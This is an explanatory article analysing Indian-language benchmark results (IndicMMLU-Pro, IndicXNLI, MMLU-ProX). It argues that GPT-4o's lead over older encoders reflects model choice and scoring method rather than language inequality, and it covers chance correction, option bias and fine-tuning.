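# Frontier and older open language models on Indian-language benchmarks, and what the gap says about language inequality

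## Indian languages, the models and the tests

Researchers compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by testing them on the same questions. *IndicMMLU-Pro* (KJ, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models the same exam in nine Indian languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38 to 45 percent of the questions correctly, while older open models answered 10 to 13 percent correctly, about the same as guessing. Readers could easily take this gap as evidence of language inequality, meaning that AI systematically serves people better or worse, or at higher or lower cost, depending on the language they use.

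The gap in that table is a model gap, the difference between two models' scores in the same language. A claim about inequality needs a language gap, the difference between one model's scores in two languages. If one model beat another by thirty points in Hindi, Tamil and English alike, that gap would not show that any of the three languages was at a disadvantage. The choice of languages, models and exam therefore matters a great deal.

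### The languages

The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution names 22 languages, known as "scheduled languages". The Census of India's *Language* (2018) reports that 96.7 percent of the population had one of them as a mother tongue in 2011. Fifteen belong to the Indo-Aryan branch of the Indo-European family and four (Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam) to the Dravidian family, which dominates the south. Santali is Austro-Asiatic, and Bodo and Manipuri are Tibeto-Burman. "Indic languages", the usual term in language technology, refers mainly to the Indo-Aryan and Dravidian languages, though benchmarks meant to cover all 22 scheduled languages also include Santali and Bodo.

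| Language | Family | Usual script | Mother-tongue speakers in India, 2011 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 528.3 |
| Bengali | Indo-Aryan | Bengali | 97.2 |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 83.0 |
| Telugu | Dravidian | Telugu | 81.1 |
| Tamil | Dravidian | Tamil | 69.0 |
| Kannada | Dravidian | Kannada | 43.7 |
| Odia | Indo-Aryan | Odia | 37.5 |
| Maithili | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 13.6 |
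| Santali | Austro-Asiatic | Ol Chiki | 7.4 |
| Bodo | Tibeto-Burman | Devanagari | 1.5 |

Only 322 million of the people counted under Hindi in the table told the census that Hindi was their mother tongue. The other 206 million named another, such as Bhojpuri (51 million) or Rajasthani (26 million), which the census grouped under Hindi. Up to 1991 it grouped Maithili there too. Good results on standard Hindi therefore don't show that a model can handle everything in the table's top row.

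Indian languages are also divided by script. Most Indian scripts descend from Brahmi, and their sets of letters largely correspond, as *IndicBART* (Dabre, Shrotriya and colleagues, 2021) points out. But Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, assigns each script its own range, so a word that Hindi and Bengali share is stored as two strings with no characters in common. Urdu's Perso-Arabic script and Santali's Ol Chiki, which was invented in the twentieth century, do not descend from Brahmi. On social media, many people type their language in Latin letters or mix it with English, and *MuRIL* (Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that the multilingual models of the time handled such text badly.

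### Low-resource does not mean few speakers

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train models on, however many people speak it. *INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way, sorting Indian languages by the number of words each has in FineWeb2, a large cleaned collection of web pages.

The amount of text FineWeb2 has in a language is not proportional to the number of people who speak it. Marathi has about six times as many mother-tongue speakers as Maithili but 110 times as much text (1.5 billion words against 14 million). At Marathi's ratio of words to speakers, Maithili would have about 250 million words. Sanskrit also has more text in the collection than Maithili, although fewer than 25,000 people reported it as their mother tongue.

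The threshold for calling a language "low-resource" is a matter of convention. Maheshwari and colleagues call Marathi low-resource and Maithili "extremely low-resource". The label refers to how much text is available, so it can apply to widely spoken languages. Other researchers have applied it to Urdu, which has 51 million mother-tongue speakers in India alone.

### Encoder models and generative models

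A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer divides the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and splitting unfamiliar ones into several pieces. The average number of tokens per word is the tokenizer's fertility, which tends to be high for Indian languages when the vocabulary includes few tokens for them.

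A model's type determines what it learns to do with tokens. To train an encoder model, developers hide some of the tokens in a passage and have the model predict them from the words on both sides. Given "The Ganges flows into the Bay of ____ near the Sundarbans", the model should assign a high probability to "Bengal". Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained XLM-RoBERTa this way on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages. The useful output is a set of numbers for each token that represents its meaning in context. Encoders are not designed to write replies.

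Developers normally get answers from an encoder by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on examples of one task. *IndicNLPSuite* (Kakwani, Kunchukuttan and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical procedure. One of its tasks was to pick the right headline for a news article from four candidates. The researchers fed the article and one candidate headline into their model, IndicBERT, and added a small layer that turned the model's output into a score between 0 and 1. Training pushed the score towards 1 for correct headlines and towards 0 for wrong ones. At test time, the headline with the highest score counted as the model's answer. The smaller version of IndicBERT chose correctly about 95 percent of the time. On a harder task, recovering a missing name from four candidates, it was right 42 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

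All of this depends on the extra layer, which starts with random values, so its scores for the options are random without fine-tuning. A tester can avoid this problem by measuring how well each option fits a blank in the text, but the result then depends heavily on how the tester sets up the blank.

A generative model learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. It writes by repeating this prediction, adding each new token to the text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, so a user can type a multiple-choice question and ask for the letter of the right option. GPT-4o and the other frontier models, the most capable ones available at any given date, are models of this type.

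Papers on encoders and papers on generative models both report "zero-shot" results, but the term means different things in each. Khanuja and colleagues fine-tuned their encoder on thousands of English examples of a task and then tested it on the same task in Indian languages, so "zero" means no task examples in the test language. Maheshwari and colleagues tested generative models with no training on the task, using prompts that contained a question but no worked examples. An encoder that does well on the first kind of test can be useless on the second.

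### The older models

Six models from 2018 to 2021 appear often in work on Indian languages. KJ and colleagues tested five of them. The sixth, Google's multilingual BERT (mBERT), is the baseline that the developers of several later models aimed to beat.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training objective | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 2018 | about 172 million | Fill in hidden tokens | 104, of which 11 Indian |
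| XLM-RoBERTa | 2019 | 270 million (base) or 550 million | Fill in hidden tokens | 100, of which 15 Indian |
| RemBERT | 2020 | about 575 million | Fill in hidden tokens | 110 |
| IndicBERT | 2020 | about 37 million | Fill in hidden tokens | 11 Indian, and English |
| MuRIL | 2021 | 236 million | Fill in hidden tokens, in single texts and in translated pairs | 16 Indian, and English |
| IndicBART | 2021 | 244 million | Restore hidden stretches of a sentence | 11 Indian, and English |

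A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The figure for IndicBERT is inferred from *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a second version covering 23 Indian languages. That version has 278 million parameters, and the paper puts it at about 7.5 times the size of the first. The two versions have little in common besides their name, so readers may need to check which one a paper means. KJ and colleagues cite the first.

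mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and RemBERT are general models that happen to include Indian languages. The other three came from people who thought that was the problem. In a model of a hundred languages, the argument went, Indian ones get a small share of the vocabulary and of the training text, so a smaller set of related languages should do better. Khanuja and colleagues trained MuRIL on Indian-language text together with English translations and Latin-letter versions of it, so that the model could use one text of a pair to fill the gaps in the other. After fine-tuning in English, MuRIL averaged 68.6 on the Indian-language parts of a standard set of tasks, against 59.1 for mBERT. With some of those tests rewritten in Latin letters, the averages were 48.9 and 21.1. For 2021 these were good models.

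Kakwani and colleagues made IndicBERT compact so that it would be easy to distribute. They trained it mostly on news articles, in passages of at most 128 tokens. A long exam question with all its options can easily exceed that length.

IndicBART does not fit neatly into either type, because it has both a six-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder, the part that writes text out token by token. In training, Dabre and colleagues hid 35 percent of the words in each sentence and had the model write out the full sentence. They also converted all the Indian-language text to Devanagari, which cut nine scripts to one and let related languages share vocabulary. After fine-tuning, IndicBART translated about as well as a general model two and a half times its size. It can generate text, but its makers fine-tuned it for translation and summarization and did not train it to answer exam questions typed in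 by a user.

The 13 models also included several small open-weight generative models, which anyone can download and run. Navarasa and Airavata, for example, are general models adapted to Indian languages. The term "older open models" therefore covers different kinds of model, and an explanation of MuRIL's low scores may not apply to Navarasa.

### MMLU, MMLU-Pro and tests in Indian languages

The exam derives from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which appeared in 2020 and was for some years the standard general-knowledge test for language models. MMLU has just under 16,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. By 2024 the best models were scoring too high for the test to separate them.

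MMLU-Pro came out that year as a harder replacement. It has about 12,000 questions in 14 broad categories, including mathematics, physics, law, health and history. Its makers dropped easy and faulty questions, added ones that need more reasoning, and raised the number of answer options to as many as ten.

The chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, is 25 percent on MMLU, which has four options per question, and slightly above 10 percent on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. A score of 28 percent is therefore barely better than guessing on MMLU but well above it on MMLU-Pro, so comparing scores across the two tests is risky.

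Both tests are in English. A researcher who wants to test a model in Kannada or Odia can translate an existing test or find questions originally written in that language.

KJ and colleagues built IndicMMLU-Pro by machine-translating the MMLU-Pro questions and their answer options, keeping the 14 categories. This method is inexpensive and gives every language the same questions, so a model's scores in Hindi and Tamil are meant to be comparable. However, translation can damage a question, and it leaves the subject matter unchanged, so a question about American law is still about American law in Kannada.

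Maheshwari and colleagues built the IndicParam benchmark from 13,207 questions in a national examination that decides who may teach in Indian universities or enter a PhD programme. The questions cover 11 languages, including Maithili, Santali and Bodo, and none were translated. However, each language has its own exam, and the exams differ in content and format. Questions about grammar and usage, rather than facts, make up nearly 28 percent of the Rajasthani set but under 1 percent of the Gujarati set. Ordinary multiple-choice questions make up 73 percent of the whole benchmark but only about a fifth of the Dogri set, which has a larger share of questions that involve matching lists or putting items in order. If a model scores lower in Dogri than in Marathi, it may be weaker in Dogri, or the Dogri exam may be harder.

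## What the comparison on translated MMLU-Pro found

KJ and colleagues reported a single accuracy score for each model in each language, the percentage of questions it answered correctly across all 14 subjects. Eight of the 13 models were tested in all nine languages. GPT-4o mini is OpenAI's smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published scores.

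| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | XLM-RoBERTa | Navarasa | IndicBART | RemBERT | IndicBERT | MuRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 44.80 | 32.33 | 12.33 | 12.43 | 11.21 | 11.41 | 10.78 | 10.87 |
| Bengali | 44.38 | 31.11 | 12.68 | 12.08 | 12.52 | 12.00 | 10.39 | 9.90 |
| Urdu | 44.18 | 31.13 | 12.53 | 10.73 | 12.11 | 11.32 | 11.63 | 11.20 |
| Marathi | 42.20 | 27.13 | 12.57 | 11.88 | 11.65 | 12.93 | 10.59 | 11.79 |
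| Gujarati | 41.77 | 28.29 | 11.92 | 11.53 | 12.14 | 12.13 | 11.06 | 10.79 |
| Telugu | 41.34 | 26.78 | 12.62 | 11.77 | 12.05 | 10.20 | 11.36 | 9.96 |
| Punjabi | 40.60 | 26.25 | 12.59 | 11.95 | 11.78 | 11.06 | 10.36 | 10.36 |
| Kannada | 38.97 | 25.75 | 13.16 | 11.88 | 11.51 | 10.87 | 11.71 | 10.62 |
| Tamil | 38.46 | 35.08 | 12.34 | 12.38 | 11.70 | 10.98 | 10.96 | 11.00 |
| Average | 41.9 | 29.3 | 12.5 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
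| Highest minus lowest | 6.3 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The researchers tested the other five models in one or two languages each. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight generative model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, scored 18.61 in Hindi, its only test language. Airavata scored 11.60 and OpenHathi 11.65, also in Hindi, and MahaMarathi scored 11.60 in Marathi. TamilLlama scored 11.53 in Telugu. Its Tamil score is 11.66 in the paper's table but 11.54 in the text, a difference too small to affect any conclusion.

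The two OpenAI models are far ahead. Llama is well behind them in Hindi, and all the other scores are between 9.9 and 13.2 percent, close to the chance level of slightly above 10 percent.

### How the researchers put the questions

KJ and colleagues explain their scoring method for only six of the 13 models. IndicBERT and RemBERT gave every answer option a score, and the highest-scoring option counted as the answer. XLM-RoBERTa and MuRIL took the question with one option at a time and scored each pair. The researchers call this a poor way to use those two models and write that fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions would have been more appropriate. They report no such fine-tuning for any of these four models, although they describe RemBERT as if it had been fine-tuned this way.

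The description of IndicBERT also mentions converting the model's choice to a letter from A to D. Most of the questions have ten options, so a program limited to those four letters could not have chosen many of the correct answers. "A to D" may just be shorthand for the full set of letters.

IndicBART wrote a reply for every pairing of the question with an option, and the researchers then used a rule of thumb to choose among the options. Their only example of such a rule is the length of the reply, which has little to do with whether an option is correct. They tested Airavata more conventionally, giving it the question as a chat message and comparing the single token it produced with the right answer.

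The paper does not give the prompt or scoring method for the other seven models, including GPT-4o, so readers cannot tell whether the instructions were in English or in the test language, or whether the prompt included worked examples. KJ and colleagues write that each evaluation took about 24 hours per language on a cluster of Nvidia A100 chips. That cannot be true of GPT-4o, which outside researchers can use only as an online service.

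The missing prompt matters because a model can score much lower on MMLU-Pro without chain of thought, the practice of writing out its reasoning before it answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), who introduced the English test in *MMLU-Pro*, found that GPT-4o scored 72.6 percent with chain of thought and 53.5 percent when it had to answer directly. On the older, easier MMLU, the difference was only 1.5 points.

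### Four gaps in one table

Readers can take several different gaps from these results, and only some of them concern language.

| Gap | Scores compared | Size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model gap | GPT-4o and XLM-RoBERTa, nine-language averages | 29.3 |
| Language gap within India | GPT-4o in Hindi and in Tamil | 6.3 |
| Language gap to English | GPT-4o in English and its average in the nine languages | 11.6 or 30.7, depending on the English prompt |
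| Gap between proprietary and open-weight models | GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both in Hindi | 26.2 |

GPT-4o's lead over XLM-RoBERTa ranges from 25.8 points in Kannada to 32.5 in Hindi. XLM-RoBERTa scores about the same in every language, so the lead is widest where GPT-4o does best. This makes the lead a poor measure of language inequality, because it would rank Hindi speakers as the worst off of the nine groups even though Hindi is GPT-4o's strongest language in the table.

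GPT-4o's scores in the Indian languages differ by up to 6.3 points, a gap too large to be noise. With about 12,000 questions per language, sampling error on a score near 42 percent is roughly 0.9 points in either direction. GPT-4o averages 43.0 percent in the six Indo-Aryan languages and 39.6 percent in the three Dravidian ones, though it scores higher in Telugu (Dravidian) than in Punjabi (Indo-Aryan). A faulty translation would also lower a score, so the gap alone does not show that GPT-4o is weaker in Tamil than in Hindi.

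GPT-4o mini's Tamil score doesn't fit the pattern of its other results. In eight of the languages, the model trails GPT-4o by 12 to 15 points, and those eight rank in almost the same order for both models. In Tamil it trails by only 3.4 points. Tamil is GPT-4o's worst language and, by a clear margin, GPT-4o mini's best. With the usual gap, GPT-4o mini would score about 25 in Tamil instead of 35. KJ and colleagues call the result a strong performance and don't explain it. The score may be 25.08 mistyped as 35.08, but 35.08 appears in both the text and the table, and a different prompt or test run could also have caused it. Until someone repeats the test, it is safer to leave this score out of any argument about languages. With Tamil included, GPT-4o mini does equally well in the two language families, but without it the Dravidian average is 3 points lower.

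XLM-RoBERTa has the smallest spread of the eight models, at 1.2 points, but it scores barely above chance, so it has little room to do worse in one language than in another. Its small spread therefore doesn't show that it is the fairest model.

KJ and colleagues did not test their models in English, so the gap to English has to be estimated from other people's tests of the original questions. GPT-4o's average in the nine Indian languages is 30.7 points below its English score with chain of thought, but only 11.6 points below its English score for direct answers. The model would lose two fifths of its English score by the first comparison and a little over a fifth by the second. The right comparison depends on how KJ and colleagues prompted the model, which their paper does not report.

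A comparison with *MMLU-ProX* (2025) suggests that KJ and colleagues asked for direct answers. *MMLU-ProX* is a separate translation of nearly the same questions, and its developers gave models five worked examples and asked for chain of thought. Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.5 in Hindi, less than two points above its IndicMMLU-Pro score, while GPT-4o scored 62.3, which is 17.5 points above its own. In the English tests by Wang and colleagues, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points but an earlier 8B Llama model's by only 3.9. The Hindi results would fit this pattern if KJ and colleagues had asked both models for an immediate answer. There could be other explanations, since better translation may help a strong model more than a weak one, and KJ and colleagues may have prompted the two models differently.

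If the clue is right, GPT-4o's gap between English and Hindi is about 9 points. Comparing its Hindi score on *MMLU-ProX* with its chain-of-thought score in English gives a gap of about 10. These figures may be unreliable, because GPT-4o scored only 59.9 in English on MMLU-ProX, lower than in Hindi and far below the 73.0 that Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) measured on the original test in *Phi-4 Technical Report*. Something probably went wrong in the English run, and the same fault may have affected other languages.

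The evidence for Llama-3.1-8B is cleaner because its two English scores are close, at 45.2 on MMLU-ProX and 44.0 in *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). On MMLU-ProX, the model scored 24.7 points lower in Hindi than in English, a loss of more than half its score. This is a language gap in the strict sense, since the method was the same in both languages. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, though, and GPT-4o's loss was probably much smaller.

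Abdin and colleagues measured GPT-4o mini at 63.4 in English, 34 points above its average in the nine Indian languages. As with the larger gap for GPT-4o, the scores may not be comparable, because the model may have used chain of thought in English but not in the Indian languages.

**The gap between proprietary and open-weight models.** The table is weak evidence that open-weight models cannot cope with Indian languages. All the models in it except the two from OpenAI have open weights, but the only recent general-purpose model among them was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and was tested in only one language. KJ and colleagues tested none of the much larger open-weight models released in 2024.

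On the Hindi portion of MMLU-ProX, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B scored 58.0 and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-70B scored 48.9, against 62.3 for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B was therefore about 4 points behind GPT-4o, compared with a gap of 26 points in the IndicMMLU-Pro table. GPT-4o's odd English result leaves some doubt about the exact gap, but Abdin and colleagues found a similar one in English, where Qwen2.5-72B scored 69.6 and GPT-4o scored 73.0. Most of the 26-point gap therefore reflects which open-weight models the researchers chose.

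### How KJ and colleagues read the scores

KJ and colleagues sort the models into four tiers. GPT-4o is in the top tier, "elite", and GPT-4o mini is in the second, "advanced". The third tier, "specialized", includes XLM-RoBERTa and Navarasa, and the bottom tier, "foundation", includes IndicBERT, IndicBART, RemBERT and MuRIL. They write that the specialized models consistently beat the foundation models, and that this highlights "the importance of both scale and specialized training".

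The labels do not seem to fit the models. XLM-RoBERTa is a general model, while three of the four models in the foundation tier were built for Indian languages. Grouping the encoder models by how their developers trained them reverses the result. The general models, XLM-RoBERTa and RemBERT, average 12.0, and the specialized ones, IndicBERT and MuRIL, average 10.9. The scores are so close to guessing, and the scoring methods so doubtful, that this reversal is not evidence against specialized training either.

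The lead is also inconsistent. Navarasa and IndicBART have nearly the same average, and IndicBART is ahead in four of the nine languages. In Urdu, Navarasa has the lowest score of all eight models. XLM-RoBERTa does better, but RemBERT scores higher than it in Marathi, and both RemBERT and IndicBART score higher in Gujarati. The models built for a single language do not stand out in that language. MahaMarathi is behind five of the older or adapted models in Marathi, and TamilLlama is behind IndicBART in Tamil, whichever of its two scores is correct.

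Specialized models also did poorly on *MILU* (2024), a test in 11 Indian languages with questions from Indian examinations. Among the more than 40 models tested, including Airavata and OpenHathi, those fine-tuned for particular languages scored only slightly above guessing, and open multilingual models did better. This makes the low scores of specialized models on IndicMMLU-Pro believable, but those scores are evidence against the claim that KJ and colleagues base on them.

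The main evidence that larger models do better is that GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini and both beat the rest, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model. Among the older models, MuRIL has more than six times as many parameters as IndicBERT but a slightly lower average score. Llama's result is probably the most useful evidence on scale, because its Hindi score of 18.61 is six points above every other open-weight model in the table. KJ and colleagues leave Llama out of their tiers, and their summary of the Hindi results names Navarasa and XLM-RoBERTa as the best non-OpenAI models.

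They also suggest that script matters, writing that Hindi and Marathi, which share Devanagari, show similar patterns while Urdu varies more. But for the two models that clearly beat guessing, Urdu scores are closer to Hindi scores than Marathi scores are. GPT-4o scores 0.6 points lower in Urdu than in Hindi, and 2.6 points lower in Marathi. For GPT-4o mini, the differences are 1.2 and 5.2 points. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar and share much of their everyday vocabulary, so if there is any pattern in these scores, it follows how closely the languages are related more than which script they use.

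## What scores near guessing say about the older models

The older models scored between 9.9 and 13.2 percent on IndicMMLU-Pro, close to the 10 percent that guessing would average if every question had ten options. But Wang and colleagues report that only 83 percent of their 12,032 English questions have ten options, and that the average question has 9.47. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), a study of how to train models on such questions, reports that the rest have three to nine.

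A guesser's expected score is the average of 1/k, where k is the number of options on a question. The ten-option questions make up 83 percent of the test, so they contribute 8.3 points. For the overall average to be 9.47 options, the other questions must average about 6.9. If they all had close to 6.9 options, they would contribute another 2.5 points, for a chance level of 10.8 percent. Their contribution would be largest if each had either three options or nine, which would put the chance level at 11.5 percent. The true figure lies between the two, and 11 percent is a reasonable estimate. KJ and colleagues kept the structure of the English test, so the same figure applies in all nine languages.

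Chance sets a minimum expected score only when a model has to pick one of the options. A generative model can reply with something else and score zero. Wang and colleagues' scoring program picks a random option whenever it can't find an answer in the reply, so a model that wrote only nonsense would score about 11 percent instead of zero.

### Correcting for chance

GPT-4o's 39 percent in Kannada looks like three times XLM-RoBERTa's 13 percent. This understates the difference, because guessing alone could account for most of XLM-RoBERTa's points. To remove the guessed points, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s) × chance. Solving for s gives the chance-corrected score:

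corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, GPT-4o's Hindi score is (0.448 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.338 / 0.89 = 0.38.

| Model and language | Accuracy (percent) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Hindi | 44.8 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, Kannada | 39.0 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini, Hindi | 32.3 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hindi | 18.6 | 0.09 |
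| XLM-RoBERTa, Kannada | 13.2 | 0.02 |
| MuRIL, Bengali | 9.9 | −0.01 |

After correcting for guessing, GPT-4o's score in Kannada is about 13 times XLM-RoBERTa's. This ratio is sensitive to the assumed chance level, rising from 12 to 17 as that level goes from 10.8 to 11.5 percent. The firmer result is that XLM-RoBERTa's best score in any language is what we would expect from answering about 290 of the 12,032 questions correctly and guessing on the rest.

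The correction also makes the language gap look a little larger. GPT-4o's accuracy is 13 percent lower in Kannada than in Hindi, and its corrected score is 17 percent lower. The correction makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare, too. An accuracy of 28 percent becomes a corrected score of 0.04 on MMLU, where chance is 25 percent, and 0.19 on MMLU-Pro.

The formula treats every answer as either known or a blind guess. A model that could always rule out half the options and guessed among the rest would score about 20 percent and get a corrected score of 0.10, without ever narrowing a question to one option. The corrected score is therefore safer to read as a rescaled raw score than as a count of known answers.

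### Sampling error and favourite options

Luck also moves a guesser's score up or down. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the expected accuracy and n is the number of questions. With p at 0.11 and n at 12,032, the standard error is 0.29 percentage points, so about 95 percent of guessers would score within 0.6 points of the chance level. Because the chance level is also uncertain, any score from 10.2 to 12.1 percent is compatible with random guessing.

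Six older or adapted models took the test in all nine languages. About two thirds of their 54 scores fall within that range, but at least 95 percent should if the models were guessing at random. Eight of XLM-RoBERTa's nine scores are above it. MuRIL's scores in Bengali (9.90) and Telugu (9.96) are below it, which is odd because lack of knowledge alone should not make a model do worse than random guessing.

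A model with a consistent bias can score above or below chance without any ability to answer the questions. If it always picks the same letter, its score is the share of questions for which that letter is correct. If the test's makers had shuffled the options perfectly, always picking A would score about 11 percent and always picking J would score 8.3 percent, because 17 percent of the questions have no option J. If the shuffling was imperfect, some letters are correct more often than they should be, and a model that favours one of them will score above chance. To reach XLM-RoBERTa's average of 12.5 percent this way, a letter would have to be correct for about 1,510 questions instead of the expected 1,320 or so.

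The answer key is public, so anyone can count the letters to check whether one is that common. Some indirect evidence already suggests that the order of the options matters. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, found that many models got their best MMLU-Pro scores with the options in their original order, and that even small changes of position lowered scores substantially. *ABCD* attributes this to positional bias. Another possible cause is that the models had seen the published questions during training, which would also favour the original order.

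XLM-RoBERTa and MuRIL scored one option at a time, so position may not be the relevant bias for them. A preference for long options or certain kinds of wording could have the same effect. GPT-4-Turbo wrote at least six of the options on most questions, and these were meant to be plausible, so the wrong answers may well differ from the right ones in length and style. A model that favored the style of the wrong answers would score below chance.

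This bias could also explain why some models' scores vary so much between languages. RemBERT scored 12.9 percent in Marathi and 10.2 percent in Telugu, a difference more than three times the margin of error. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether RemBERT has more knowledge in Marathi or picked different options more often in each language.

### Getting an answer out of an encoder

The older models' results depend heavily on which of three common methods a tester uses to make an encoder answer a multiple-choice question.

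The simplest way to give an encoder a multiple-choice test is to have it fill in a letter. The tester writes out the question and its lettered options, adds "The answer is ____", and compares the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and so on in the blank. This takes no extra training, but it works only if the model has learned what belongs in such a blank. When Doddapaneni and colleagues trained the second version of IndicBERT, they put a label naming the language at the start of each text, then had the finished model fill in the label for new sentences. Without fine-tuning, it was right at least 93 percent of the time in 17 of 18 languages. It got none right in Manipuri, because the test sentences used a different script from the training text. Ordinary web pages and news articles give an encoder very little comparable practice with exam letters.

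A tester can instead put each option into the text and measure how well it fits. The usual method hides the option's tokens one at a time, records the probability the model gives each one, and combines these probabilities into a score. When options differ in length, the ranking can depend on how the probabilities are combined. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.01, and another has three tokens with a probability of 0.1 each. Multiplying the probabilities favors the first option (0.01 against 0.001), while averaging them favors the second (0.1 against 0.01). Neither rule is obviously right, and both reward familiar phrases whether or not they are true. Words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces also distort the score, because the visible pieces make the hidden one easier to predict.

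The third way is to add a classifier, the small layer that Kakwani and colleagues used to choose headlines. For each option, the encoder produces a list of numbers, typically 768 in a base-sized model. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the option's score.

Before fine-tuning, the classifier's weights are random. With two options, its expected accuracy is exactly 50 percent, because every set of weights that picks the right answer has an equally likely counterpart, with all the signs reversed, that picks the wrong one. This holds however much the encoder has learned about the language or the subject. The encoder's output may contain the information needed to answer, but the classifier has not yet been trained to use it.

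With ten options the argument is less exact. An unusual option, such as a very long one, tends to get either the highest or the lowest score, so accuracy can differ from chance if right answers are unusually long or short. Any single set of random weights also has its own consistent biases, which apply to all 12,032 questions. An untrained classifier can therefore score further above or below 11 percent than sampling error would explain. The older models' results fit this pattern well. KJ and colleagues report no fine-tuning for the four encoders that scored the options, so untrained classifiers are a likely explanation, though their description doesn't confirm this.

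### The same encoders after fine-tuning

Doddapaneni and colleagues tested several of these encoders as their developers intended. Their benchmark, IndicXTREME, has nine tasks, each in up to 18 languages. For eight of the tasks, they fine-tuned each model on English examples and then tested it in Indian languages.

Two of the tasks most resemble question answering. In IndicXNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In IndicCOPA, it chooses the more plausible of two possible causes or effects of an event. The table lists the results beside the same models' averages on IndicMMLU-Pro.

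| Model | IndicMMLU-Pro (chance 11) | IndicXNLI (chance 33) | IndicCOPA (chance 50) | IndicXTREME average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 12.5 | 69.7 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| MuRIL | 10.7 | 72.4 | 58.9 | 53.3 |
| IndicBERT, first version | 11.0 | 42.8 | 51.0 | – |
| mBERT | – | 54.7 | 51.7 | 39.6 |
| IndicBERT, second version | – | 73.0 | 62.7 | 57.8 |

MuRIL did no better than guessing on the exam but has a corrected score of 0.59 on IndicXNLI. The first version of IndicBERT remains weak even after fine-tuning, and its score on IndicCOPA is still no better than guessing. None of the models does very well on IndicCOPA, so fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a good result.

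The overall averages exaggerate the distance between the models because they include a ninth task, which Doddapaneni and colleagues ran without fine-tuning. The models had to find a sentence's translation among about a thousand candidates, and XLM-RoBERTa was right 3 percent of the time, against 52 percent for MuRIL and 69 percent for the second IndicBERT. XLM-RoBERTa's score is another example of how badly an encoder can do on a task it hasn't been trained for. Over the eight fine-tuned tasks, the averages are much closer, at 63.0 for XLM-RoBERTa, 66.8 for MuRIL and 67.2 for the second IndicBERT.

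In *INDICXNLI*, Aggarwal, Gupta and Kunchukuttan (2022) created the sentence-pair test by machine-translating an English one into 11 Indian languages. They also translated the 392,702 training examples, which let them compare ways of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning first on English and then on the test language worked best, with average scores across the 11 languages of 76 percent for MuRIL, 75 for XLM-RoBERTa, 67 for mBERT and 66 for the first IndicBERT.

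The Odia results from Aggarwal and colleagues show why chance-level scores need careful interpretation. XLM-RoBERTa scored 32 percent in Odia after fine-tuning on Odia examples alone, about what guessing among three labels would earn. But the same model scored 67 percent in Odia after fine-tuning on English alone, so the 32 percent must reflect a failed training run or a fault in the testing. mBERT scored between 33 and 39 percent in Odia however they fine-tuned it. Its original training text included no Odia, and it did far better in most of the other languages, so its low score probably does mean that it cannot read Odia.

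mBERT's Odia score has controls, because the same method worked for other models in Odia and for mBERT in other languages. The older models' scores on IndicMMLU-Pro have no such control, because none of the encoders clearly succeeded in any language.

Because the older models score near guessing on IndicMMLU-Pro, their ranking there is close to worthless. XLM-RoBERTa comes first and MuRIL last, yet MuRIL does better than XLM-RoBERTa on seven of the eight fine-tuned tasks in IndicXTREME. The order of the languages is no more reliable. MuRIL's best language on IndicMMLU-Pro is Marathi and its worst is Bengali, but on IndicXNLI it scores 74.5 percent in Bengali and 70.6 in Marathi. XLM-RoBERTa scores almost the same in Hindi and Urdu on IndicMMLU-Pro, but on IndicXNLI it scores 75.2 percent in Hindi and 65.3 in Urdu.

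### Fine-tuned encoders against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, two groups of researchers compared fine-tuned encoders directly with the generative models of the day, and the encoders often won.

*MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on 16 datasets in 70 languages, usually with eight worked examples in the prompt. On XNLI, the multilingual test that IndicXNLI is based on, the larger version of XLM-RoBERTa averaged 79.2 percent after fine-tuning, compared with 75.4 for GPT-4 and 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. XLM-RoBERTa also beat GPT-4 at recognizing paraphrases, labelling parts of speech and finding names in text. GPT-4 did much better on commonsense reasoning, with 89.7 against 69.2. These averages include many languages from outside India.

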